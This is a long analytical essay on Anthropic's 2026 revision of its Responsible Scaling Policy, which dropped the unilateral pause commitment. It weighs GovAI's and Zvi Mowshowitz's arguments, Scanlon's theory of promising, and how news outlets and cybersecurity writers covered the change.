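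One commenter also questioned whether the legal outlook was so bleak. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, a company commits to proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. That sounds close to the rule Anthropic had just dropped. It is weaker in practice because the company makes the determination itself, but it shows that regulation still included the idea.

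Anthropic's position had changed little by the autumn. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's filing from before it sold shares to the public. He concluded that Anthropic still would not slow down on its own and wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers, judge the decision by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

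They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They worry less about this than other critics, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. Because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, they think the change could still be good overall, although Anthropic largely sets and grades its own goals.

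Their comparison is a sensible guide to what Anthropic should have done in February 2026 if they are right that it would not have paused. But Anthropic had more choices than these three. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Neither measure would have left the field to a competitor, so the argument against a unilateral pause doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

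### Good reasons and broken promises

Most of Karnofsky's arguments are about whether the old policy was good. The danger of pausing while others continue is the strongest reason for changing it, and the difficulty of securing models against state attackers explains why the issue was becoming urgent. The grey zone and the pressure on staff show faults in the old design, but Anthropic could have fixed them in other ways. Even Habryka, who believes Anthropic should stop scaling, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was right, though he would still hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

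None of this shows that Anthropic made no promise, and some of it suggests that it did. If everyone at Anthropic had understood that the board could revise the commitment when it became too burdensome, declaring a model dangerous would not have threatened the company so seriously. Staff felt pressure because they expected the policy to have consequences. Karnofsky complains that people treated the policy as a hard commitment, and people inside the company seem to have done so too.

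Other parts of the defense do concern the promise. Karnofsky says he always saw the RSP as a first version and expected fundamental changes, and METR's original proposal included an escape clause. This supports his claim that he personally was consistent, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic was, because the company wrote its first policy before he worked there and chose much stricter wording than METR had suggested.

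Kaplan said, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn". That is defensible if he means Anthropic's overall strategy, which has always been to stay near the front of the field and try to make AI safer from there. But it doesn't describe the pause commitment well, since Karnofsky calls the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3".

Bowman's explanation is the best available excuse, because people often forgive a broken promise when circumstances change unexpectedly. Karnofsky notes that hopes for strong regulation were near their peak when companies began adopting RSPs, so Anthropic's optimism was understandable, and the political disappointment excuses part of the reversal. But Anthropic gives competition as its main reason, and it had already considered that problem when it made the promise. Both METR and Anthropic addressed it in writing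 in September 2023.

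## Zvi Mowshowitz's argument in "A Matter of Trust"

In "A Matter of Trust", published on 1 April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may have been right to drop the pause commitment. He argues that the company still broke promises people had relied on, and that it should face consequences either way.

Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and later ran a medical research company. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours introduced him in its podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* as someone who had spent as much time as anyone in the world following AI over the previous two years. He thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, but also that Anthropic does more good than harm. He relies heavily on Oliver Habryka and Drake Thomas for what employees said, so his essay mainly contributes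 an argument and adds little independent evidence.

Mowshowitz argues, roughly, that people expected Anthropic to stop when its safeguards fell short, and that Anthropic gave up that rule when it looked too burdensome. In his view, only the anger that would follow made the rule hard to drop. Anthropic has now shown that it will accept the anger, so he concludes that what it calls a commitment is really a statement of what it currently intends. Outsiders therefore have to decide how far they trust its leaders' judgement, and other companies and governments will find it harder to cooperate.

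### Credit for saying so openly

Mowshowitz starts by thanking Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep its promises. He thinks that openly abandoning a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, and that the worst course would have been to change the policy quietly just before a release. Anthropic had come close to that in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, although it explained the change in its changelog.

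Mowshowitz also suspects that the old rule had already stopped guiding decisions. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, he thought, Anthropic was mostly going ahead whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. If he is right, version 3.0 made the policy more honest without changing the company's behavior much. But the preceding months would then look worse, because Anthropic was still publishing a commitment it no longer really used.

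### The price of a justified breach

Mowshowitz argues that even a correct decision has consequences for the company that makes it. He is replying to defenses of version 3.0, most of which try to show that the change was correct. He says essentially nobody, including people who want Anthropic to pause, thinks it should have kept the old commitments merely because it had made them.

Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn noticed that the two sides seemed to be using different kinds of ethics. Critics talked about duties and broken promises, while defenders talked about the greater good. Habryka answered that both were right, and that Anthropic could be right to abandon the policy and still have to answer for breaking its word. He even thought pausing because of the RSP would be a mistake, since it would look as if Anthropic had accidentally promised something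 foolish, taken itself out of the race, and then tried to hold everyone else back.

Habryka said there is also a good argument from consequences for holding promise-breakers accountable, though he didn't spell it out. Presumably, the argument is that if a company faces no penalty for breaking a promise whenever it has a good reason, it can promise freely, benefit from the trust, and look for a good reason later. A penalty gives it a motive to be careful about what it promises.

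Ordinary promises work in much the same way. Suppose you promise to drive a friend to the airport, but on the way you find an injured stranger and take them to the hospital instead. You did the right thing, but you still owe your friend an apology and perhaps the taxi fare.

Mowshowitz is less clear about what Anthropic owes, saying only that it depends on the circumstances. His concrete demands are modest: Anthropic should admit that it broke its commitments, stop using the word "commitment" for things it can revise, and accept that people will trust it less. Thomas partly met the first demand by saying that he and his colleagues showed poor judgement, but he was speaking for himself, and the company bears more responsibility than he does.

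### Anger as enforcement

Karnofsky complained that people had treated RSPs as hard commitments and, in Mowshowitz's reading, took the angry reaction to version 3.0 as one more reason to avoid such commitments. Mowshowitz thinks this is backwards, because the prospect of anger enforced the commitments. He agrees that public goals make a company more likely to act, but he expects them to have little effect once its leaders decide they don't want to.

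Mowshowitz overlooks here the laws in California and New York that require AI companies to follow their own published safety frameworks. In *Dive Into The Details*, a follow-up essay published two days later, he himself wonders whether avoiding violations of those laws is why Anthropic says its Roadmap goals are not commitments. But a company can stay within such a law by amending its framework first. The states can penalize Anthropic for ignoring its policy, but the consequences of changing it still come mostly from the reaction of employees, customers and the public. His claim therefore holds for Anthropic's breach, which was a change to the policy.

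Anger did little to enforce the promises. It didn't prevent the change but may have delayed it, since more than a year passed between the first internal discussions and the announcement.

One reader of the newsletter objected to relying on anger at all. The reader was distressed that critics were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI "for laughing at the idea of safety". That description is unfair to OpenAI, which has published its own safety framework, but the worry about incentives is real, because a company that sees how Anthropic is treated could conclude that it should promise as little as possible.

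I think critics can mostly avoid this by judging how dangerous a company's conduct is separately from how far to believe what it says. Anthropic asked for and received more trust than OpenAI, so it could lose more credibility and still be the safer company. Critics would make the reader's mistake if they opposed Anthropic more strongly than a more reckless rival simply because Anthropic had disappointed them. Mowshowitz doesn't do this. He criticizes Anthropic at length but still expects it to behave much better than its weakest rivals.

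### "Committed" and "intending"

After version 3.0 came out, Anthropic's staff kept using the word "committed". Jared Kaplan said that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, "we are committed to doing as well or better". Mowshowitz objected to the word because Anthropic had just shown that it would back out of commitments when it changed its mind. He also read Kaplan as promising only to match the least responsible major rival. That reading is unfair, because Kaplan was describing a situation in which every competitor behaves well. But Kaplan offered much less for a situation in which some don't.

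Thomas got a similar response. Charles Foster, who follows AI companies' disclosures, had pointed out that Anthropic seemed to be the first leading developer to publish a particular claim about the gap between its internal and public models. Thomas replied that under version 3.0 Anthropic "is committed" to doing this again for sufficiently more capable models. Habryka asked him not to use the word "committed" again so soon after it had gone "very badly", and suggested "intending". He said that if Anthropic later failed to publish, he could not accuse anyone of breaking a commitment, because they would point him to Karnofsky's essay explaining that it wasn't one. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy" as a compromise, but Mowshowitz preferred "intending".

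Thomas's phrase is more accurate, because people can drop an intention without telling anyone, whereas Anthropic needs a board decision to change its policy and has to publish the new text. Thomas also says that Anthropic abides by its published policies and that people should criticize it loudly whenever it fails to. He rejects the idea that it committed itself to anything in perpetuity. But listeners will hear "committed" and forget the rest of his phrase. One reader suggested saying "Anthropic's policy is to do X". This is probably the best wording, since people know that an organization has to follow its policy today and may change it next year.

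The philosopher Robert Long thought the disagreement was partly semantic, because the two sides meant different things by "commitment", but he agreed with Habryka about what the word suggests. He thought anyone who had called the RSP a commitment should have fought the change or should now take responsibility for the decision to break it.

Long is right that much of the quarrel is about the word "commitment". Hubinger and Habryka could read the same sentence in version 1.0, agree on what it required, and disagree about whether Anthropic had promised to keep it. But Anthropic chose to write "public commitment", and fewer people would have expected the rule to last if it had written "our current policy is to pause".

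### Scanlon's account of promising

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind people. Some think we can bind ourselves simply by saying so, while others think the duty comes from a social practice of promising. T. M. Scanlon grounds the duty in the expectations that a promise creates. His account is useful here because it offers a test that doesn't depend on whether anyone said "I promise".

Scanlon calls his rule Principle F. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets it out, a person A must do X for another person B when all of these conditions hold:

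- A freely and deliberately makes B expect X from A, unless B agrees to let A off.
- A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
- A is trying to give B that assurance, and has good reason to think it has worked.
- B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions. A wants B to know this, and each is aware of what the other knows.

The duty disappears if B consents to release A, or if A has some special justification.

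Habryka's private conversations fit this surprisingly well, if he remembers them correctly. He wanted assurance, employees knew it, and they told him that the RSP bound the company. Nobody asked him to release Anthropic from anything. The main difficulty is that, even if the employees were sincere, only the board could decide whether Anthropic paused, so Anthropic has the duty only if it let them speak for it.

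There is also a philosophical objection. In *Limited Assurance*, Lewinsohn (2021) imagines a high school senior, Jacob, whose father fears he will join the army. Jacob never promises not to, but he reassures his father by listing his reasons for staying home, including his objections to the war, his shin splints and his plans with the love of his life. Then the relationship ends, he changes his mind about the war, and he prepares to enlist. Jacob seems to have met all of Scanlon's conditions, but Lewinsohn thinks he doesn't owe it to his father to stay, though he would if he had promised.

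If Lewinsohn is right, an employee who only explained why Anthropic would probably pause did not make a promise, so Hubinger did not make one when he forecast "a reasonable chance" of a pause. Lewinsohn's argument wouldn't apply to the employees who, by Habryka's account, told him that the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to.

The published policy is a harder case, because Anthropic qualified it. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains that a speaker can avoid the duty by saying something like "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind." Scanlon argues that giving this warning is so easy that nobody can reasonably complain about having to keep an assurance they chose not to qualify.

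Anthropic wrote that its policy would evolve, but the emergency language in version 1.0 weakened that qualification. The later escape clause strengthened it, so on Scanlon's account Anthropic owed the most to people who relied on the 2023 text. Anthropic could have avoided most of the problem by adding a sentence in 2023 saying that the board might drop the pause commitment if competitors didn't adopt something similar.

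Anthropic might also have a special justification. Lewinsohn lists the kinds that Scanlon recognizes, including emergencies and cases where keeping the promise would be immoral, and considers adding dramatic, unforeseen changes that neither side caused. Competition wasn't unforeseen, because Anthropic wrote about it when it made the pledge. The exception for promises that would be immoral to keep fits better, because if pausing alone would make a catastrophe more likely, as Karnofsky believes, Anthropic shouldn't do it. This would excuse the company from pausing in a particular case where the danger was real, but it is a weaker reason for canceling the general duty before any such case has come up.

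Scanlon's account helps the critics in one respect. Karnofsky asked who had been harmed, and nobody named anyone. Philosophers who base promises on reliance would see that as a serious gap in the critics' case, because they think a broken promise wrongs someone only if it causes a loss. On Scanlon's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a broken promise wrongs people who reasonably believed it, even if they lost nothing.

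### Impressions left uncorrected

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have known what people believed about the pause and about pushing the frontier, and that it let them keep believing it. Principle F does not cover this, because it applies only when someone is *trying* to give assurance, and much of what he complains about was never an assurance to anyone in particular.

Scanlon's other principles about misleading people are less demanding. According to Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a handout for a philosophy course, Principle F is the only one of the four that requires people to do what they led others to expect. The other three let them give a warning or compensation instead. Thomsen describes the underlying wrong as intentionally or negligently leading someone to form a reasonable but false expectation about what you will do, when it matters to them.

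This fits the pause commitment quite well. Thomas admits that Anthropic helped create the impression, so it owed people a warning once it had reason to think the impression was false. It gave one in February 2026, before any pause came due. That was early enough for anyone counting on Anthropic to stop at a future threshold, but too late for anyone who had taken a job there while the change was already under discussion.

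The case about the frontier is weaker. The message may have changed as people repeated it, and a company can't be responsible for every exaggeration of what its employees said at a party, though it is responsible for correcting those it knows about and benefits from. Nobody has shown how much Anthropic's leaders knew.

Scanlon's theory also has a well-known problem that bears directly on Mowshowitz's conclusion. If the duty to keep a promise comes from the expectation it creates, then a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one has no duty to keep it, which seems absurd. *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (Encarnacion, 2024) argues that Scanlon's theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises, and modifies the theory to avoid this.

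If Mowshowitz persuaded everyone that Anthropic's commitments are only intentions, then on the unmodified theory, Anthropic's own unreliability would release it from any obligation under them. People who distrust Anthropic therefore have a reason to keep holding it to its published policies. Calling the commitments "intentions" is a fair warning to anyone who might rely on them, but it also gives the company an easy excuse.

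### How much one broken pledge shows

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says he never believed in the RSP, asked others to learn from having been wrong. As far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to do something safe but expensive in the future had reneged "as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he allowed was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind so that he could sell it to Google and get an ethics board. According to Yudkowsky, Google then broke its promises about the board.

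Mowshowitz agrees, and says that people who doubted the commitments win "Bayes points", meaning they deserve credit for giving a higher probability to what happened. Suppose a skeptic thought there was a 90% chance that Anthropic would drop any given safety pledge, and a supporter thought there was a 30% chance. When Anthropic drops the pause commitment, the evidence favors the skeptic by three to one.

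But Anthropic also kept its pledge to have ASL-3 safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4. The skeptic had given that only a 10% chance and the supporter 70%, so this outcome favors the supporter by seven to one. Together, the two outcomes favor the supporter by seven to three. General cynicism was a poor guide here. The best forecast was closer to Habryka's 2023 prediction that Anthropic would pay for the ASL-3 safeguards and would not pause.

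Yudkowsky advises people to count only how things end up and to ignore promises that have not yet come due. This is sensible because it keeps people from celebrating announcements. But it also favors cynical conclusions, since a promise with no end date is never finished, even though it can be broken at any time. Yudkowsky doesn't need to prove that he privately disbelieved the RSP, but he would need a clear advance prediction to earn credit as a forecaster, and nobody has produced a written one.

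A better argument for distrusting Anthropic's next pledge comes from the reason Anthropic gave for dropping this one. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that once a company has decided the race is better with it taking part, "you can never decide not to race". Competition is unlikely to be weaker next time. A pledge that could make Anthropic lose its place near the front of the field therefore deserves very little trust, even if its leaders make it sincerely.

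Most of the pledges in version 3.0 don't require that. Publishing a Risk Report takes staff time and might be embarrassing. The duty to delay a highly capable model applies mainly when Anthropic is well ahead or when its rivals are careful too. Competition gives the company much less reason to break these pledges, so they are easier to believe, but they protect the public less. One broken pledge doesn't show that the new ones are worthless, and Mowshowitz doesn't quite think they are. He writes that from now on there are "no commitments, only statements of intent", but also that the new ones "don't matter zero". In his follow-up, he says the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the requirement for high-level approval matter most.

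Mowshowitz also promises to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Few critics offer that, and he asks readers to remind him if he forgets. But the test is hard for Anthropic to pass, and failing it wouldn't prove much, since a company with good enough safeguards would have no reason to pause. Smaller sacrifices would also be informative, such as delaying a profitable release by a few weeks because of a bad safety finding.

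### Trust in Anthropic's leaders, and cooperation with others

Under version 3.0, Anthropic often has to make a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, and it usually judges that argument itself. Mowshowitz writes that "maximum flexibility means requiring maximum trust". He thinks a company can always convince itself if the release is important enough, and he would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments. He trusts Anthropic more than those companies but less than he would like, partly because he finds it defensive about the harm it might do by speeding up AI development.

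Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for refusing to give in to the Pentagon, even if its particular choices were unwise. He has more hope for a stand that a company takes now than for one it promises to take later. That seems right, because Anthropic's leaders knew roughly what they stood to lose by refusing, whereas in 2023 they could only guess what they would lose by pausing in the future. But refusing a customer's demand is a different kind of test from holding back their own best model while a competitor releases one, and Mowshowitz sees no reason to expect Anthropic's limits to be as firm in that situation.

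Finally, Mowshowitz worries that if the company best known for caution won't accept a burdensome limit, its rivals will have an easy excuse to refuse one too. He expects this to embolden people who want to go ahead regardless. Governments may also find it harder to act. Karnofsky has argued that it is much easier to require what companies have already committed to, and Mowshowitz points out that this is a reason for companies to make commitments.

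Mowshowitz also sees the case for Anthropic's new position. Anthropic went first in the hope that others would adopt something equally strict, and if nobody did, it makes sense to say openly that it will hold back only if its rivals do too. A rival then gets something in return for its own restraint. This is a reasonable way to start a negotiation, but the rival has to believe that Anthropic would keep its promise. After February 2026, a careful rival or government would probably want inspections and penalties in writing before it agreed.

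## How the press and the cybersecurity community judged the change

Most people who heard about version 3.0, including many of Anthropic's customers, probably learned of it from the news. Reporters got the main point right, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop when its safeguards fell short. They were less reliable about how strict that pledge had been, when Anthropic must still delay a model, and why the company made the change.

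### The first news stories

TIME first reported the change on 24 February, in an interview with Jared Kaplan. According to the wiki Issuepedia, it wrote that Anthropic was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". That is accurate. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Overhauls Core Tenet of Its Safety Policy*, TIME described the pledge as a promise not to release a model unless the company could guarantee proper safeguards beforehand.

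Some outlets made the old pledge sound stricter than it was. Semafor wrote that Anthropic would stop training at a certain threshold "unless it could be certain that AI would be safe". Landymore wrote in Futurism, in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, that the company had to "guarantee" proper guardrails. Version 2.2 did not require certainty. To release a model under ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. Nobody could have kept a pledge that required certainty, so the mistake makes the old policy look naive as well as strict.

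Semafor also called the old rule a "binary trigger", which is only partly right. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. But version 2.2 also required Anthropic to pause training on any equally capable model until the security was in place. Semafor described the new system only as "more flexible responses", so its readers could not tell what Anthropic still had to do.

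Semafor attributed a remark about "tying [ourselves] to the mast" to a board member. Karnofsky used nearly the same phrase in an essay he published that day, which he wrote as an employee giving his own views. Semafor probably mistook him for a board member.

CNN's errors were more serious. Duffy and Eadicicco wrote that Anthropic was replacing its guardrails with a "nonbinding safety framework". In its announcement, Anthropic applied that word to the goals in its Roadmap, not to the whole policy. The RSP has always been voluntary, but version 3.0 still gives Anthropic duties, including publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

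CNN also reported that Anthropic had said the old policy could hinder its ability to compete in a growing market. The announcement doesn't contain that argument. Anthropic wrote that dangerous abilities were hard to measure, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the later requirements alone. Kaplan's remarks to TIME show that competition mattered, but he and the policy presented competition as a safety problem. Reporters had good reason to suspect a commercial motive, but they should have presented it as their own suspicion and not as something Anthropic had admitted.

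CNN reported that the "race to the top" Anthropic hoped for had not happened. Anthropic, however, had listed it among the old policy's successes, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks. CNN may have been closer to the truth, since Drake Thomas concedes that other developers adopted little of substance.

Bloomberg gave the best account of the new rule. Purnell, in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, reported that Anthropic would no longer delay dangerous development "if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor". Purnell attributed this to the company's blog post, but the condition appears only in Appendix A of the policy. Purnell also left out the other case in which Anthropic must delay, when all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Both duties apply only to highly capable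 models, so Anthropic does not have to delay a dangerous model that is less capable.

The Wall Street Journal chose a milder headline, *Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments*. "Dials back" was arguably fairer than "drops" or "ditches", because Anthropic kept part of the policy. City AM ran the strongest headline, *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, which suggests that Anthropic abandoned the whole policy.

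City AM also reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. giga.law's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment* describes the condition in almost the same way. Both descriptions make version 3.0 sound stricter than it is, because real doubt about a competitor's progress is enough to free Anthropic from its duty to delay, even if the competitor has released nothing. giga.law also wrote that Anthropic "previously paused" work on dangerous models. Anthropic had promised to pause, but it finished its ASL-3 safeguards in time and never had to.

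Other reporters confused the safeguards Anthropic already used with the ones it had promised for the future. Purnell wrote that Anthropic had loosened its commitment to maintaining its guardrails, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that the company was changing its policy to lower its guardrails. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but gave up its promise to stop if it lacked the stronger safeguards that later models would need. The change did not immediately reduce protection for customers using Claude in February 2026, but the public lost an assurance about more powerful models.

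### Details the reporters left out

CNN, Bloomberg, Semafor and Futurism left out the escape clause, so their readers would have thought the old pledge was unconditional. Anthropic encouraged this mistake by not mentioning the clause in its announcement and by saying in the new policy that the old one applied regardless of what other developers did. Reporters on deadline had little reason to look for a footnote that contradicted the company's own summary.

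Of the four outlets, only Bloomberg mentioned any condition under which Anthropic must still delay a model. Anthropic was again partly at fault, because its announcement did not mention those conditions. Reporters had less excuse for leaving out the Risk Reports, which Anthropic presented as one of the three main elements of the new policy. CNN described the Roadmap but not the Risk Reports, and the other three outlets mentioned neither.

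These omissions mostly made the change look larger than it was, because readers weren't told about the exception in the old policy or the remaining duties in the new one. They matter most to readers who want to know whether Anthropic still has any rules, and much less to those who relied on the pause commitment, since Risk Reports don't require Anthropic to stop anything.

### Anthropic's founding purpose

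Landymore made the harshest accusation in the news coverage, writing in Futurism that the new policy "flagrantly contradicts the organization's entire raison d'etre". The headline called the pledge "Supposedly the Whole Point of the Company". He pointed out that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it had gone astray, and that the company then presented itself as the responsible company in a reckless industry. He also cited Dario Amodei's statement that he held back a powerful model in the summer of 2022 because he was worried about its risks, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and got the attention.

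Landymore therefore thought Anthropic's purpose was restraint. He saw "a kernel of truth" in the argument that Anthropic would achieve little by pausing on its own, but he didn't think this justified giving up on leading by example. He pointed out that political climates change and that public demand for AI safety will probably grow. This is a reasonable objection to basing a long-term policy on a temporary political disappointment, though Anthropic could also restore the commitment if the politics improved.

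Purnell put more emphasis on money, presenting the change as part of a shift in which AI startups that once focused on helping humanity "turn their attention to profit and success". The full story, which The Star (2026) also carried, reported that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $380 billion and that both it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. It added that OpenAI had become a more traditional for-profit company and had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to avoid a pause, but these facts don't show that profit decided the matter, and OpenAI's history is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

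Anthropic gave TIME a different account of its purpose, saying it was founded on the premise that useful safety research requires building models at the frontier. If that is true, pausing while rivals continue would mean giving up the work the company was founded to do, and removing the pause commitment protects that work. Kaplan could then sincerely deny that Anthropic was making a U-turn.

Amodei's later writing fits this account, but also gives Landymore some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, Amodei (2026) says he came to ask not just whether to build AI but how. He thinks the danger depends on developers' choices, such as whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". So on his own view, building and studying powerful models isn't enough, and a careful company must also be prepared to stop.

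Anthropic wrote the pause commitment about two years after its founding, so it cannot literally have been the reason the company exists. But it was the clearest public test of whether Anthropic would put safety first when safety conflicted with its other goals. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, described the pledge as core to the company's safety effort. Saying that Anthropic removed an important check on how it pursues its purpose is more accurate than saying it abandoned that purpose.

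Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policy always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The same article reports that criminals had used Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware. In Khlaaf's view, Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used as marketing, and the announcement was meant to show that it was "open for business".

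Khlaaf's first complaint is about the scope of the RSP, which Anthropic deliberately limited to catastrophic risks. Someone who thinks those risks are exaggerated may reasonably care little whether the company keeps a promise about them. Her second complaint, about Anthropic's motive, is harder to prove. Version 3.0 certainly removed something that could have worried investors, but Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms two days later, which was odd for a company trying to show that it wanted more business. A company can want more customers and still refuse some uses of its product, so the refusal doesn't settle the question of motive, but it does make it unlikely that safety was only a veneer.

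### The cybersecurity industry and vendors' promises

*Does Anthropic deserve the trust of the cybersecurity community?*, an opinion article published by the security news site Help Net Security on 12 March 2026, considers the change from a customer's point of view. The site also lists the article under *Looking Glass Public Relations*, apparently the author's employer, which would explain the author's interest in Anthropic's brand. The article is therefore better evidence of how the company's reputation looked from within the security business than of what security engineers thought about AI safety.

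The author argues that the cybersecurity industry depends on trust. Buyers have to believe that a supplier will behave as promised, that a software flaw rated critical really is critical, and that a company claiming to comply with European privacy law does so. They can check only some of these claims, and not continuously. AI makes the problem worse because companies now use models to review their code, manage their vulnerabilities and design their defenses. In the author's view, they are trusting AI suppliers more than businesses have ever trusted a software supplier, while their own rules for managing AI have not kept up.

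The RSP doesn't cover most of what these buyers need. It contains no promise to protect a customer's source code or keep a service running, and buyers can put such promises in a contract. The article's argument depends on an inference about Anthropic's character: if the company would change its best-known promise when it became a burden, a customer might wonder whether it would keep its others. That worry is sensible but limited, because a customer can often sue a supplier who breaks a contract, whereas no contract required Anthropic to pause.

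#### The attack path

The article places version 3.0 in a rapid series of events. Before the Super Bowl, Anthropic spent millions on advertisements that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, with headlines such as "Betrayal" and "Deception". On 20 February it launched Claude Code Security, which unsettled investors in security companies. Four days later it published version 3.0, and then it refused the Pentagon's demands and lost its contract. More than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Anthropic's lawsuit. The author also supports it, but thinks the stand against the Pentagon overshadowed the change to the safety policy.

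The author thinks trust often erodes through "a chain of individually defensible decisions", and compares this to an attack path. An attacker who finds no single disastrous flaw in a company's network may still use one minor weakness to reach the next, until the combination gives access to something valuable. A security team that examines each weakness separately could decide that none is urgent.

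The comparison suggests a useful way to judge Anthropic, but the article applies it to the wrong events. Only one of the events loosened a commitment. An advertisement and a product launch don't weaken a safety promise, and refusing to give in to the Pentagon probably made Anthropic more trustworthy. Anthropic's revisions to the policy between October 2024 and May 2025 fit the comparison much better. Anthropic could give a reason for each revision, but someone who read only the latest one would have missed how much the policy had changed.

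The author worries that a long legal fight could change Anthropic, but doesn't accuse the company of being devious or evil. The article names Kodak, Enron, BlackBerry and Boeing as once-admired suppliers that lost their good reputations. These examples show that a good reputation can disappear, but they have too little in common to help much in predicting whether Anthropic's will. Enron committed fraud, for example, while Kodak mainly failed to adapt to new technology.

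#### The canary

The article's best-known image is probably the canary, which miners used to take underground because bad air affected it before it affected people. The author writes that a canary is useful because it "doesn't negotiate" and doesn't look at what the other canaries are doing before it passes out. Anthropic was supposed to give the AI industry a similar warning, but under version 3.0 it has to check on its competitors first. The author calls this "not a safety system" but "a press release".

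The main loss is a warning that outsiders would have found credible. If Anthropic had stopped training a profitable model, they would have had a strong reason to believe the danger was real, because a company seldom gives up that much money for show. A written warning costs less and is easier to dismiss. The Center for AI Safety also worries that, as companies watch one another, looser commitments will speed up AI development, which will give each company another reason to loosen its commitments.

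But the image exaggerates the difference between the two policies. Since at least October 2024, an escape clause that the article doesn't mention had allowed Anthropic to take competitors into account. The company must also still acknowledge significant risks from its models, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Competitors can therefore affect how Anthropic responds to a danger, but they shouldn't affect whether it reports one. How useful those reports are as warnings depends on how candid the company is.

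#### "Quietly" published

The article says Anthropic "buried" the important change in the text of version 3.0. It also says, wrongly, that the company "quietly published" the new version. Anthropic published an announcement and the full policy on the same day, and one of its founders gave TIME an interview. TIME posted its story at 3 p.m. Eastern that day, and other large news organizations soon followed. Obsolete had a better case for complaining about a quiet change in 2025, when the summary on Anthropic's website did not mention the promise the company had removed.

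The second claim is fairer. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 discussed the old policy's problems at length and described the new structure, but never used the word "pause". Readers could learn that some requirements were very hard to meet alone and that Anthropic now wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments", but they had to work out for themselves that the company no longer promised to stop. Kaplan was much clearer in TIME, so Anthropic didn't hide the change from the public, but it should have stated the change as plainly in its own announcement.

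#### The verdict

The author answers the headline's question with "Right now, I'd say yes," but would pause before letting "a vendor steeped in ambiguity" become so deeply embedded in a company's source code and security systems, and leaves the decision to the reader. This is a sensible position for a buyer, who can trust a supplier today without making it impossible to replace. A company can use Claude to look for flaws in its code while keeping its own engineers able to do the work and testing a second supplier. People who took jobs because of the pause commitment had no comparable way to limit their risk.

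### Other security practitioners

Other security professionals have mostly discussed trust in Anthropic in connection with its products and research. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, examines the company's decision to limit access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The essay says Anthropic appears to be trying to act responsibly, but argues that about fifty selected companies can't replace the whole research community. It asks Anthropic to give access to more academics and specialists, including people who work on medical devices and industrial control systems. Anthropic also needs this kind of outside scrutiny if people are to believe its Risk Reports.

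In July, *Anthropic AI controversy raises cyber trust concerns* (Tarre, 2026) collected reactions to reports that Claude contained hidden markers aimed at users in China. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam called the matter "an AI attribution and trust issue". The markers didn't surprise her, since software companies have used watermarks and similar devices for decades, but she was concerned about the precedent of AI suppliers placing hidden signals in the material their models process. Her complaint is more directly about openness than the objections to version 3.0 are, because customers can't judge a practice they don't know about.

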